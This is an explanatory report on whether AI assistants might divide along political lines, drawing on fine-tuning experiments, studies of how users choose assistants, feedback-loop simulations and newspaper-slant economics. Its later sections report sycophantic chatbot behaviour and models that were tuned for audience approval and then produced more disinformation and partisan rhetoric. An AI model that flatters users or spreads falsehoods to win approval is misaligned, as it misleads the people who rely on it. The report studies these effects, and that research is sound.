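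The researchers found the same pattern with 200 economics questions. Training on right-leaning and left-leaning answers shifted the copies in opposite directions on criminal justice, the environment and moral reasoning, none of which appeared in the training data. Their answers about holiday planning and food also shifted, but their answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the model infers what kind of person would give the training answers and answers other questions as that person would.

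They also put five of the training examples in a prompt to the original model, which moved it in the same direction as tuning did, but much less. Prompting experiments such as Yuan and colleagues' may therefore understate what tuning can do, even though comparing endorsement with rejection exaggerates the effect. Finding out which error is larger would require tuning a model on moral judgments.

This training data differs from a party's everyday verdicts because a language model wrote the answers to fit a political type, so nearly every example leaned the same way politically. Real Democrats and Republicans give much the same answers about rent and infidelity, so training data built from their verdicts would contain far fewer political clues. The effect was also weaker when the answers had a chatbot's usual tone, as most developers would write them.

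Some changes in a model's politics have nothing to do with the politics of the training data. Even the copy of GPT-4.1 tuned on balanced economics answers ended up to the right of the original. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that tuning on ordinary tasks such as summarisation changed models' scores. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), training a Qwen model to support certain sports teams changed its answers to political questions, though it was unclear why they changed as they did. So if tuning a model on Republicans' moral judgments changes its politics, the raters' politics may not be the cause.

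### The missing experiment

The decisive experiment would tune models on real Democrats' and Republicans' verdicts about everyday conflicts, then test the models on politics. Researchers would first ask large samples from both parties to judge the same few thousand dilemmas, leaving out any with political content. This screening looks feasible, because when Zhao and colleagues had people check 120 of the Reddit posts that their filter had kept, the checkers could infer the author's politics from only one.

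The researchers would then tune several pairs of copies of the same model.

| Pair of copies | Training data | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Party pair | Each party's verdicts on all the dilemmas | To test what the objection predicts |
| Random pair | Verdicts from two random halves of the whole sample | To measure how far copies drift apart by chance |
| Large-gap pair | Each party's verdicts on the dilemmas that divide the parties most | To test whether everyday morals can carry politics at all |
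| Contested pair | Each party's verdicts on abortion and immigration | To check that the method can detect a political shift |

One writer should phrase all the training answers, because tone can carry political clues. A second round could use the participants' own reasons, since a model might learn politics from the reasons even when the verdicts are the same. For example, a Democrat and a Republican may both side with the bride, one because the choice is hers and the other because marriage is a private matter before God. The researchers should also train each copy several times to separate real effects from chance.

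The political test would cover contested issues that the training had left out, in varied wording and with no information about who was asking. Let $L$ be the share of answers that agree with the Democratic majority. The result is the gap within each pair:

$$T = L_{\text{Democratic copy}} - L_{\text{Republican copy}}$$

Suppose the Democratic copy agrees with the Democratic majority on 74% of questions and the Republican copy on 62%, so $T$ is 12 points. The raters' politics have probably carried over if random pairs typically differ by 3 points, but the gap is weak evidence of that if random pairs often differ by 10. Both copies lean left, as the original model probably did, but the test depends only on the gap between them.

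A rough calculation shows how much political information everyday verdicts might contain. Suppose a share $p$ of one party gives a certain answer to each dilemma and a share $1-p$ of the other party does. Someone who starts with no idea which party's verdicts they are reading, and knows these shares, would need about

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{(2p-1)\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

verdicts to be 20 to 1 confident of the answer. On contested issues that split the parties 80–20 and 20–80, four verdicts are enough. On everyday dilemmas that split them 52–48 and 48–52, it takes about 940. Tuning sets often contain thousands of examples, so the information could be there even if the parties hardly differ on any single dilemma. Whether tuning would pick up such a faint pattern is another matter, since a model can learn to give good family advice without it.

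If the party pair moved apart by much more than the random pairs, that would directly support the objection's claim about tuning. If only the large-gap pair moved apart, an assistant would acquire a party's politics only when the developer concentrated its training on dilemmas that divide the parties. If only the contested pair moved apart, a developer could match a group's values on matters such as weddings and rent without giving the assistant the group's politics, and would need to worry about taking sides only on issues that are already political.

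## Do people choose assistants that share their politics?

In experiments, Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants, but the gap is moderate when the assistants are real products. A brand name or a list of news sources can be enough to make their choices differ. People in both parties rate neutral answers highest. Nearly all of this evidence concerns political and factual questions, and it may not apply to family dilemmas, where users may not notice that an assistant has a political leaning.

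The objection depends on people choosing assistants that share their politics. If conservatives are content with the assistant they already have, a company gains little by building them a new one.

### Four assistants and a cash reward

The most direct test is *Political identity drives choice of large language models*, a 2026 working paper by Heseltine, Bail and colleagues. In their experiment, 1,884 Americans evaluated answers from four AI systems and then chose one to rely on, and were paid for accuracy. The team varied whether participants saw the systems' brand names or neutral labels, and whether political or general-knowledge questions came first. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, which shares most of its authors with the first paper, summarises the experiment and uses its figures to simulate the AI market.

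Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by 10.3 percentage points in the first task and by 19.9 points in the later, paid one. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to pick Grok and less likely to pick Claude.

In a hypothetical market with only two assistants, each more popular with one party, a gap of 19.9 points would mean that about 60% of each party chose its own side's assistant and 40% the other. A gap of 10.3 points would mean a split of about 55 to 45. In either case, both assistants would still have politically mixed users.

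The payment matters because people can use an unpaid choice to show support for their side. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, note that partisan bias often shrinks considerably when researchers pay people to be accurate about well-known statistics and debunked headlines. As their title indicates, payment does much less when the claims are new to people. Choosing between chatbots may be more like judging a new claim, because few people know which assistant makes fewer mistakes. A Republican may therefore sincerely expect Grok to be more accurate.

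The gap was twice as large in the paid choice, but by then participants had also seen more of the assistants' answers. Either the payment or the additional answers could have widened it.

### The name and the answers

Neither of those gaps shows how much of people's preference came from the brand and how much from the answers. The rate at which people returned to an assistant they had preferred earlier is more informative. It was 71% overall, and the persistence values used in the simulation imply about 77% when people could see the names and 65% when they couldn't. Choosing at random among the four assistants would give 25%. Brand names therefore seem to add about 12 points of loyalty, but most of the loyalty doesn't depend on them. The rest isn't necessarily political, since people could also have liked an assistant's accuracy or tone.

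People will also choose an assistant by its politics before reading any of its answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) offered 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots. Both ran on GPT-5.1, but the researchers restricted each to news outlets from one side and told it to reflect that side's outlook. Participants saw only a description of each bot with examples of its outlets, such as The Guardian and Mother Jones for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other. Among liberals, 88.8% chose the left-leaning bot, as did 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

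Liberals and conservatives differed by 53 points in their choice of bot, far more than the 19.9 points among real assistants. The larger gap makes sense because these participants had almost nothing except politics to choose by. Even so, more than a third of the conservatives picked the left-leaning bot.

An assistant's political reputation can differ from the slant of its answers. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that Americans who rated models' political answers in late summer 2025 judged Grok the most left-slanted of the major models, despite its "anti-woke" marketing. A Republican choosing by reputation would have picked Grok, despite having good reason to avoid it based on its answers. Preliminary work by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, which He and colleagues cite in their fact-checking paper, suggests that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over the more neutral Perplexity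 for fact-checks.

Grok's answers have changed since then, so its reputation may now be more accurate. But the preference for Republican candidates that IBTimes UK reported appeared through the developer interface, where few ordinary users would have seen it.

### Whose advice people follow

Whether people choose assistants that share their politics is a separate question from whether only those assistants can persuade them. In the fact-checking experiments, participants rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after consulting a bot. Among those who chose their own bot, correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines by an average of 1.09 points and lowered trust in false ones by an average of 0.85.

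In a companion study, 412 people used both bots in turn. The one that shared their politics raised their trust in true headlines slightly more, but the researchers call the difference negligible. On false headlines, it made no difference how far people thought the bot's politics were from their own. The bots' wrong verdicts also swayed people, including those who had picked the bot themselves. A conservative might therefore avoid the left-leaning bot when given the choice and still believe most of what it says.

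An explicit warning has more effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT was less persuasive when the researchers had told participants it was biased against their party. People may forgive a political lean more easily when they notice it themselves than when they are warned about it, or they may defend their own beliefs harder than their opinion of a headline. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which explanation is right.

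*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's advice changed people's moral judgments even when it came without reasons. The paper also explains an old reason to expect people to prefer moral advisers like themselves, which is that they assume similar advisers reason as they do and so follow their advice more readily. On that theory, a chatbot should instead have little influence, because it isn't similar to anyone.

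Trust also depends on what the adviser recommends. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants trusted advisers who recommended sacrificing one person for the common good more than advisers who recommended doing nothing (4.66 versus 3.92 on a seven-point scale). People may trust an adviser more when they approve of the recommendation.

### Same values, different verdict

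Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the verdict from the reasons, both of which a like-minded adviser usually shares with the user. They gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers. The researchers used the questionnaire to determine which verdict each person's values favoured.

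In one dilemma, the user has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the replies were:

- **Same verdict, same values.** Go to the party, because being there shows that you care.
- **Same verdict, other values.** Go to the party, because turning up strengthens your reputation.
- **Other verdict, same values.** Stay at home, because caring for a friend also means not exhausting yourself.

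Participants said which adviser they would ask about a similar decision. They then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing their advice, and could turn all three down. The table shows the shares among people who chose an adviser, and the last column shows the share who turned down all three.

| Task | Same verdict, same values | Same verdict, other values | Other verdict, same values | Chose no adviser |
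|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about a similar dilemma | 31% | 29% | 40% | Not an option |
| Consult on a personal matter | 41% | 30% | 29% | 11% |
| Draft advice to a friend | 38% | 32% | 29% | 27% |
| Act in a personal matter | 34% | 33% | 33% | 37% |

When people could read the replies, they most often chose the adviser that started from their values and reached the opposite conclusion. If that is typical, people who want advice don't just want to hear their own views repeated. For example, a bride who prizes her independence might like to hear that accepting her parents' ceremony for one day is a small concession that would give her more freedom in the marriage.

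The result is less secure because Park and colleagues inferred which verdict people favoured instead of asking them. Someone can score high on caring for others and still want to stay at home and work, so some people who seemed to want a challenge may have picked the adviser they agreed with. The preference was also weaker for dilemmas, like the bride's, that set independence or novelty against convention and security. In the later tasks, no adviser had a statistically reliable lead.

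Park and colleagues matched AI advisers to personal values and didn't compare political parties, but their results suggest that people with the firmest values are the hardest to match with a like-minded assistant, because they are more likely to want no AI adviser at all. When choosing whom to consult, the third of participants with the strongest value priorities picked "none of them" 17% of the time, compared with 5% for the third with the weakest.

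### Why people say neutral and choose otherwise

The best evidence against sorting comes from Hall, Westwood and Grimmer's survey on models' political answers. Democrats and Republicans each liked answers slanted toward their own side more than the other party did. But Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest for quality. A company seeking the largest possible audience could reasonably take this, along with Republicans' greater interest in models told to be neutral, as a reason to offer one balanced assistant.

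Some of this apparent preference for neutrality may be a preference for agreement, because people are less likely to see slant in answers they agree with. Republicans saw more left-wing slant in every major model than Democrats did. If a Democrat calls a mildly liberal answer neutral and rates it highly partly because they agree with it, the survey counts that as a preference for neutrality.

In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall suggests that users want neutral answers when they reflect on it, but also like a chatbot that tells them what they want to hear. The essay cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o unusually flattering. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and said it would rely less on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up during a conversation records how an answer felt, whereas a survey asks people to step back and judge it.

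The two kinds of evidence also measure different decisions. In Hall's survey, people compared pairs of answers without seeing which assistant wrote them. Ordinarily, people choose an assistant based on what they have heard about it, usually before reading its answers. Someone can prefer neutral answers and still choose Grok because they believe it is the neutral one.

Habit is probably stronger than either. In Heseltine and colleagues' experiment, 71% of people went back to an earlier favourite, and the other three assistants averaged just under 10% each. The odds of choosing the old favourite over any particular rival were therefore about 7 to 1, while shared politics gave odds of only 3 to 2 in the imaginary two-assistant market. On these figures, a Republican who already liked the Democrats' favourite would be nearly five times as likely to go back to it as to switch to the Republicans'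 favourite. This overstates the effect of habit, since some people return to an assistant because they like its politics. But the experiment also left out price, spreadsheets and other everyday uses, which would further weaken the effect of politics.

Once people have sorted into different assistants by politics, habit can also keep them there. A Republican whose first assistant was Grok will tend to keep using it, even if a rival becomes more conservative.

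### Choosing an adviser for the wedding

Users can sort by an assistant's moral advice only if the advice is politically coded, meaning that they recognise it as belonging to one political side, whether or not anyone intended it. Advice about abortion is usually coded this way. The bride who is told "The marriage is yours, so listen kindly and then decide" might find the advice modern, selfish or sensible, but she has no obvious reason to hear it as Democratic.

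People might still choose an assistant because they agree with it. Suppose, as before, that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans side with the bride, and that two assistants give opposite verdicts. If everyone chose the assistant that agreed with them about this wedding, the parties' choices would differ by only 4 points, a fifth of the gap in the paid experiment.

Small differences could add up over many questions. Suppose one assistant always gave the verdict slightly more popular with Democrats, the other always gave the opposite verdict, and users compared them on 100 unrelated dilemmas with the same 52–48 split. About 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans would agree more often with the first assistant. But people usually bring one problem to the assistant they already have and don't see what another would have said.

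Partisan sorting is more likely to reach moral advice indirectly. A conservative who picks Grok for its reputation on politics will probably ask it about weddings too, because most people don't keep a separate chatbot for family matters. Members of the two parties could then take their private dilemmas to different assistants without noticing anything political about the advice. How many people would do this depends on how many choose an assistant with politics in mind. Hall and co-authors estimated in 2025 that 1 in 5 Americans were asking ChatGPT about politics. The rest had less chance to learn its political leaning.

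## Can user feedback and competition drive assistants apart?

Competition can push companies that sell to a divided public towards opposite sides. User feedback can do the same even if no company intends it, and researchers have produced this effect in small models with artificial users. Whether it would happen in the real market depends mainly on how strongly people react to an assistant's politics and how closely each model follows its own users, and nobody has good measurements of either.

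### Why rival newspapers take opposite sides

Economists have studied the same problem in newspapers. In *The Market for News*, Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) describe two ways to report a rise in unemployment from 6.1% to 6.3%. One report has the headline "Recession Fears Grow" and quotes a critic of the government. The other has the headline "Turnaround in Sight" and quotes an optimistic stock market strategist. Neither contains anything false, but each leaves out what the other includes.

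Their mathematical model assumes that readers enjoy stories that confirm their beliefs but dislike heavy distortion. A reader's satisfaction with a paper is

$$U = u - c\,s^2 - k\,(n-b)^2 - P$$

where $u$ is the value of reading any news, $s$ is how far the paper has bent the story, $n$ is the story as printed, $b$ is the reader's belief and $P$ is the price. The weights $c$ and $k$ set how much the reader dislikes distortion and disagreement.

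If all readers share a belief, every newspaper slants towards it, and competition lowers prices but doesn't make the newspapers more accurate. If readers disagree, a newspaper with no rival aims for the middle, unless beliefs are so far apart that it gives up on some readers. Two rival newspapers move apart, and each slants towards a point 1.5 times as far from the middle as its most extreme reader's belief.

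The papers slant that far because it lets them charge more. Suppose readers are spread evenly from −1 on the left to +1 on the right, both weights are 1, and the papers slant towards −1 and +1. Each has half the readers and charges 2. If the left-wing paper moves out to −1.5, the two papers become less alike, so a price cut wins fewer readers and both can charge more. The left-wing paper's price rises to 2.29 and its share of readers falls to 46%, so its revenue rises by 5%. Its rival has the same incentive, and they settle at −1.5 and +1.5.

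Many people pay nothing for an AI assistant, which weakens this incentive. If both papers in the model were free, each would gain readers by moving towards the other. A company that owned both papers wouldn't slant them beyond its readers' beliefs either, because it would have no price war to avoid. By the same logic, a company that sold liberal and conservative versions of one assistant would make them about as partisan as its customers wanted.

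Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, tested whether newspapers follow their readers' politics. They first looked for phrases that one party used much more than the other in Congress in 2005. For example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and Democrats 35 times, while Republicans said "estate tax" 46 times and Democrats 195 times. They then measured how often 433 daily newspapers used such phrases in their news coverage.

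Newspapers in more Republican areas used more Republican language. Readers' politics explained about 20% of the variation in this slant, and the owner's identity explained about 4%, which could be due to chance. The true shares are probably larger, because the researchers estimated that nearly two-thirds of the variation in their measure of slant was error. A newspaper can also influence its readers' politics, but the link remained when the researchers predicted each area's politics from its church attendance, which a local paper is unlikely to change.

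Gentzkow and Shapiro also estimated that a typical newspaper would lose about 18% of its variable profit by moving one standard deviation away from its most profitable slant, though with a wide margin of error. Their results are good evidence that news companies cater to their customers' politics. But because they treated each newspaper as a local monopoly, the results don't test whether rivals push each other to extremes.

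### How assistants differ from newspapers

The comparison fits AI assistants in some ways. A few large companies compete for a politically divided public, and Democrats and Republicans already differ somewhat in which assistant they choose. A company that ignored its users' politics could lose some of them to a rival.

Training a leading model, however, is extremely expensive, and a company that appeals to only one party has fewer customers to pay for it. This favours assistants that most people can tolerate. But adapting a finished model is cheap, so one company could train a single model and sell several partisan versions of it. High training costs therefore limit the number of companies more than the number of political slants. Cheap adaptation doesn't always work, since Gab's Arya still gave mostly left-leaning arguments in The Washington Post's test.

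People also use assistants for much more than news or moral advice. In the user survey behind *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Claude scored highest for technical tasks, and 31% of its users were developers. A developer who dislikes Claude's answers about abortion may well keep using it for code. A political slant that users dislike would probably cost an AI company much less than the 18% that Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated for a newspaper.

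*Beyond Benchmarks* also describes how users freely combine assistants, because switching only takes another browser tab. This could make political sorting easier. Our developer could keep using Claude for code and ask Grok about abortion. Each company would then get its political feedback from people who preferred its assistant's politics, even if its users as a whole were politically mixed.

Using several assistants could also limit the damage. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, someone who reads both newspapers can learn the facts each leaves out. The bride could likewise ask two assistants and hear the best reasons on both sides, although she would still have to decide which verdict was right.

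Unlike a newspaper, whose editors choose its slant, an assistant can pick one up from its users' feedback without anyone deciding that it should.

### Learning from a narrow audience

Computer scientists had described this kind of feedback loop before anyone applied it to political chatbots. In simulations from *Competing AI* (2020), prediction programs specialised more when users were more likely to pick the program that suited them best. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) gives the example of a service that works badly for young customers. They leave, so the service collects less data about them and puts even less weight on serving them well.

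In *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) modelled a market in which each user has a favourite company. The user chooses that company with a fixed probability and otherwise picks the company whose model works best for them. They proved that when that probability is at least one half, in some markets a company ends up with a model that suits its loyal users perfectly and is arbitrarily bad for everyone else. This can happen even if a single model could have served the whole population well.

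The researchers also found that companies can avoid this outcome by training partly on a rival's answers, if the rival is a good source, such as a market leader that serves the whole population well. AI developers already train models on other models' outputs, which may be one reason assistants from competing companies lean the same way, though similar training text could also explain it. Narang and colleagues tested their theory on film ratings, census data and product reviews, not on political or moral questions.

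### Two copies, two audiences

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* applies the idea to language models. The researchers tuned one copy of a model on feedback from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and another copy on feedback from an audience with those proportions reversed. They did this with Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mistral-7B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B.

For each of 500 Pew survey questions, the model wrote eight answers, and 50 synthetic users each picked one to prefer and one to reject. Each synthetic Democrat or Republican always preferred the available answer that was most popular among real members of that party. The researchers then trained each copy to favour the preferred answers.

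The two copies of each model answered 160 other questions that divide the parties, with no information about the user. On average over five runs, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen, 20.6% for GPT-OSS and 12.1% for Mistral. In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave more Democratic answers on average than the other copy.

Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, since the researchers didn't measure how often copies trained on the same mix of feedback would disagree. Gentler training reduced the disagreement to 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

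Using synthetic users also exaggerates how much the parties differ, because it leaves out disagreement within each party. Suppose again that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans side with the bride. Every synthetic Democrat would side with her and every synthetic Republican with her parents, so 90% of one audience and 10% of the other would support her. With real people, the figures would be 51.6% and 48.4%. The distortion is smaller on the questions the researchers used, where the parties do disagree, but the method would be very misleading for most family dilemmas.

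The researchers also checked whether feedback on some subjects changed answers on others. They divided the questions into four subjects: foreign policy; government and media; economics and welfare; and culture, identity and immigration. They then trained new copies without any questions from one subject and tested them only on that subject.

Qwen's copies still disagreed on an average of 39.8% of the questions (33.7% with a different prompt format), and their answers differed in the expected political direction. Mistral's copies showed a stable political difference mainly on economics and welfare. GPT-OSS's copies also disagreed, but the direction varied with the subject and the prompt. Feedback about taxes could therefore change what some models say about abortion, but this isn't a general rule. The tests on individual subjects were also small, with at most 48 questions each and only eight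 on foreign policy.

More feedback made the copies disagree more, even when it only repeated the same preferences. In a separate experiment with an even smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 20.6% of questions with 10 synthetic users per question and 32.9% with 50.

The researchers used the same small model to test a remedy. They gradually replaced each copy's partisan feedback with pooled feedback, which comes from the whole population instead of one assistant's own users.

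| Share of feedback that was pooled | Questions on which the copies disagreed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

With fully pooled feedback, the copies learned from separate random samples of the same population, so the remaining 3.8% roughly estimates how much disagreement comes from chance. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

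The 75% row is probably the most realistic. In that row, a quarter of the feedback came from the 90–10 audiences, so the two copies' feedback differed about as much as if one audience were 60% Democratic and the other 40%. The 19.9-point gap in the experiment where people chose an assistant for a cash reward implies roughly the same split. With this much sorting, the copies disagreed on about a tenth of highly partisan questions, compared with nearly a third under the 90–10 split.

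A company can pool feedback without its rivals' data by paying a representative sample of people to rate answers, though someone still has to decide whose ratings should count.

### When small differences grow

The tuning experiments cover a single round of learning, so the researchers also simulated 100 rounds with 5,000 users and four assistants. Users have political positions from −1 (left) to +1 (right), in two equal groups centred on −0.4 and +0.4. The assistants start close to 0, with small random differences. In each round, every user picks an assistant, usually one with similar politics, and each assistant then learns from the users who picked it.

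An assistant's position $z$ changes according to the rule

$$z(t+1) = z(t) + \eta\,[f - z(t)] - \lambda z(t)$$

where $f$ is the average position expressed in its users' feedback. The number $\eta$ sets how far the assistant moves towards its users in each round, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls it back towards a neutral point at 0.

Suppose first that the audiences never change. An audience that is 90% right-leaning has an average position of 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4, or +0.32. With $\eta$ at 0.05 and $\lambda$ at 0.01, an assistant that starts at 0 moves to 0.016 after one round and 0.031 after two. It stops moving when the pull from its users balances the pull back to neutral:

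$$z^* = \frac{\eta f}{\eta + \lambda} = \frac{0.05 \times 0.32}{0.06} \approx 0.27$$

The assistant covers half that distance in about 11 rounds. An assistant with the opposite audience settles at −0.27. If the company raises $\lambda$ to 0.05, the two assistants settle at +0.16 and −0.16. If both learn from pooled feedback that averages 0, they settle at 0.

In the full simulation, users could also switch assistants as the assistants changed. Small initial differences attracted slightly different audiences, whose feedback made the assistants more different, which in turn attracted more sharply divided audiences. An assistant that began slightly to the left usually ended up well to the left, and starting and final positions correlated at 0.974. Shuffling the feedback so that each assistant learned from randomly chosen users removed most of the divergence. The divergence was stronger when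 users had a habit of returning to the same assistant.

This spiral starts only if an assistant's users are, on average, further from the centre than the assistant is, by enough to overcome the pull back to neutral. In a simpler market with two assistants, every user is at −0.4 or +0.4. One assistant's audience is split 60–40 towards −0.4 and the other's is split 60–40 towards +0.4, so the audiences' average positions are −0.08 and +0.08.

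The same 60–40 split can lead to almost complete segmentation or to none, depending on where the assistants start. If they start at −0.05 and +0.05, their users are further from the centre than the assistants and pull them apart. With the same $\eta$ and $\lambda$ as before, the assistants end up at about −0.26 and +0.26, each with an audience that is about 89% from one side. If they start at −0.10 and +0.10, their users are closer to the centre and gradually pull them back together.

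The choice experiment measured how people sorted between assistants, but not how far apart they thought the assistants were. The researchers considered perceived positions of ±0.05, which would mean that people sort over very small political differences, and ±0.10, which would make them half as sensitive. Their main simulation assumes the greater sensitivity, near the top of the range they consider plausible. They report that their evidence is consistent with outcomes both with and without a spiral.

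Most current assistants lean left but have users from both parties. If those users are on average closer to the centre than the assistants, learning from their feedback should make the assistants less partisan. That could change if enough conservatives stopped using them, because the remaining users would be further to the left on average.

The simulation leaves out price, quality and everything else people want from an assistant, and a round doesn't correspond to any particular length of time or a new model release. More importantly, nobody has tested whether people would sort themselves between the two tuned copies. The researchers suggest testing this directly by having people choose between the copies without knowing which is which. If Democrats and Republicans made similar choices, the copies' differences would be too small to keep the spiral going.

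Outsiders also can't tell how much commercial models learn from their users, because companies disclose little about it. OpenAI promised in 2025 to rely less on short-term feedback, which probably corresponds to a smaller $\eta$ in the simulation.

### One assistant with two sets of answers

An assistant can give each user a different answer, whereas a newspaper prints much the same edition for everyone. A company that wants to please both parties may therefore need only one assistant.

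Researchers trained a single copy each of Mistral, Qwen and GPT-OSS on equal amounts of Democratic and Republican feedback, labeled with each synthetic user's party. They then asked each model new questions, sometimes as a Democrat and sometimes as a Republican. Mistral's answers changed with the user's party on 19–24% of the questions, and Qwen's on only 3–4%. The results for GPT-OSS depended on the prompt format.

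In the earlier experiment, Qwen's two copies had moved furthest apart and Mistral's had stayed closest together. Some models may therefore respond to divided feedback by adopting one audience's politics, and others by learning to tell audiences apart. This is tentative because it rests on three models with one training run each.

Personalised answers could reduce political sorting between assistants, because a conservative who gets conservative answers from ChatGPT has less reason to switch to Grok. But users could still get different moral advice from the same product, as they can from any sycophantic assistant. Pooling feedback from both parties wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because the training feedback in this experiment was already balanced between them.

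### Tuning for approval and honesty

Competition can also damage an assistant's honesty without splitting its audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different biographies, who chose the message they preferred from each pair.

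The researchers trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In one version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked new messages for false claims and other faults. The table shows results for text feedback. A model no better than its untrained version would win 50% of comparisons against it.

| Model and task | Wins against untrained version | Fault | Before training | After training |
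|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Populist rhetoric | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen's social media posts. The relative increase is large, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Llama's posts became more accurate with the same training. The paper's summary also reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama and the disinformation figure from Qwen.

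The harm also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described audience members by age, income and other demographic facts instead of with biographies, populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims still increased on average. Election disinformation hardly changed on average, and harmful encouragement in social media posts fell slightly. Only one test of the trained models' appeal used real people, who preferred Llama's new product descriptions to the old ones in 56% of 925 comparisons. Real users who knew the facts might reject false claims that a simulated audience missed.

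Even so, pooling feedback wouldn't solve one problem found in the study. Each model learned from a varied audience rather than a single party, and some of its messages still became more partisan. Before training, one model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution. After training, it wrote about "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Campaign statements are meant to win votes, so the effect may not carry over to moral advice. If it did, an assistant tuned for the bride's approval might exaggerate how unreasonable her parents were, whichever party she supported.

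But people don't always reward an assistant for taking their side. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger or whether to support a public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning before making each decision. In between, some talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to a more sycophantic version of it, and the rest had no chatbot.

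Even the ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for participants' first thoughts than against them. Participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, but this difference could be due to chance. The ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together than if they had decided alone. The sycophantic version had a weaker effect, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot.

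These results count against the assumption that companies can always win users by agreeing with them more. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current assistants may already offer about as much agreement as people want. But the participants had short conversations, mostly about economic decisions, and people in a bitter family dispute might want more support. The study also didn't compare liberal and conservative assistants, and someone who dislikes flattery may still prefer an assistant that shares their politics.

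## What do owners and governments press for?

An assistant's owner can change its politics without waiting for users' feedback, and so can a government with enough power over the company. So far, owners have found it easier to change particular answers than a model's overall political lean. Governments usually press every company they deal with in the same direction, which makes separate assistants for separate political camps less likely. But they can make assistants political by deciding which views count as neutral.

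### Two chatbots with a political brand

In July 2025 a user of X, Musk's social network, asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day a new version of Grok answered "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning people have too few children to replace themselves.

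Brookings recounts this episode in its comparison of seven chatbots, carried out in autumn 2025. The researchers asked whether chatbots had moved right along with Washington. They gave each one the Political Compass Test and a 16-question Pew quiz, asked every question three times in separate chats, and kept the most common answer. They then compared the results with a 2024 analysis by Rozado.

The mainstream assistants that answered were still on the left, and only Grok had clearly moved. It shifted right on the compass quiz, but Pew's quiz still classed it as an "establishment liberal". The two quizzes cover different topics, so an owner who corrects the answers that annoy him could easily produce this mixed result.

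Arya, which Gab markets as Christian and conservative, followed its branding more closely. It was the most conservative of the seven chatbots on both compass scales and landed in the furthest-right group on Pew's quiz. On the quiz question about rating the parties out of 100, Arya gave Republicans 70 and Democrats 20, while nearly every other chatbot gave both 50 or declined to answer.

Arya was also erratic. Its three answers were not all the same on 42.5% of the questions, which is roughly what would happen if it departed from its usual answer one time in six. It also garbled the answer options, for example writing "agreeStrongly" instead of "Strongly agree".

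Yet Arya leaned left in The Washington Post's test the following June, although it presented both sides in 47% of its answers, according to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*. Gab may have changed the model between tests, but the test format probably matters too. The quizzes made Arya pick from a list, while the Post let it write 30 words. A model can learn to pick the conservative option and still write arguments that reflect its earlier training.

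### Why a new lean is hard to produce

Developers train their models on much the same text. Brookings names Reddit, whose users lean left, and Wikipedia as major sources. The Decoder suggests that xAI trained Grok on the same data as its rivals, or even on their outputs. Some companies build on another company's finished product. Truth Social's Truth Search relies on Perplexity, an AI search service that draws on sources from across the internet, and Truth Social seems to have changed little except which outlets the tool cites.

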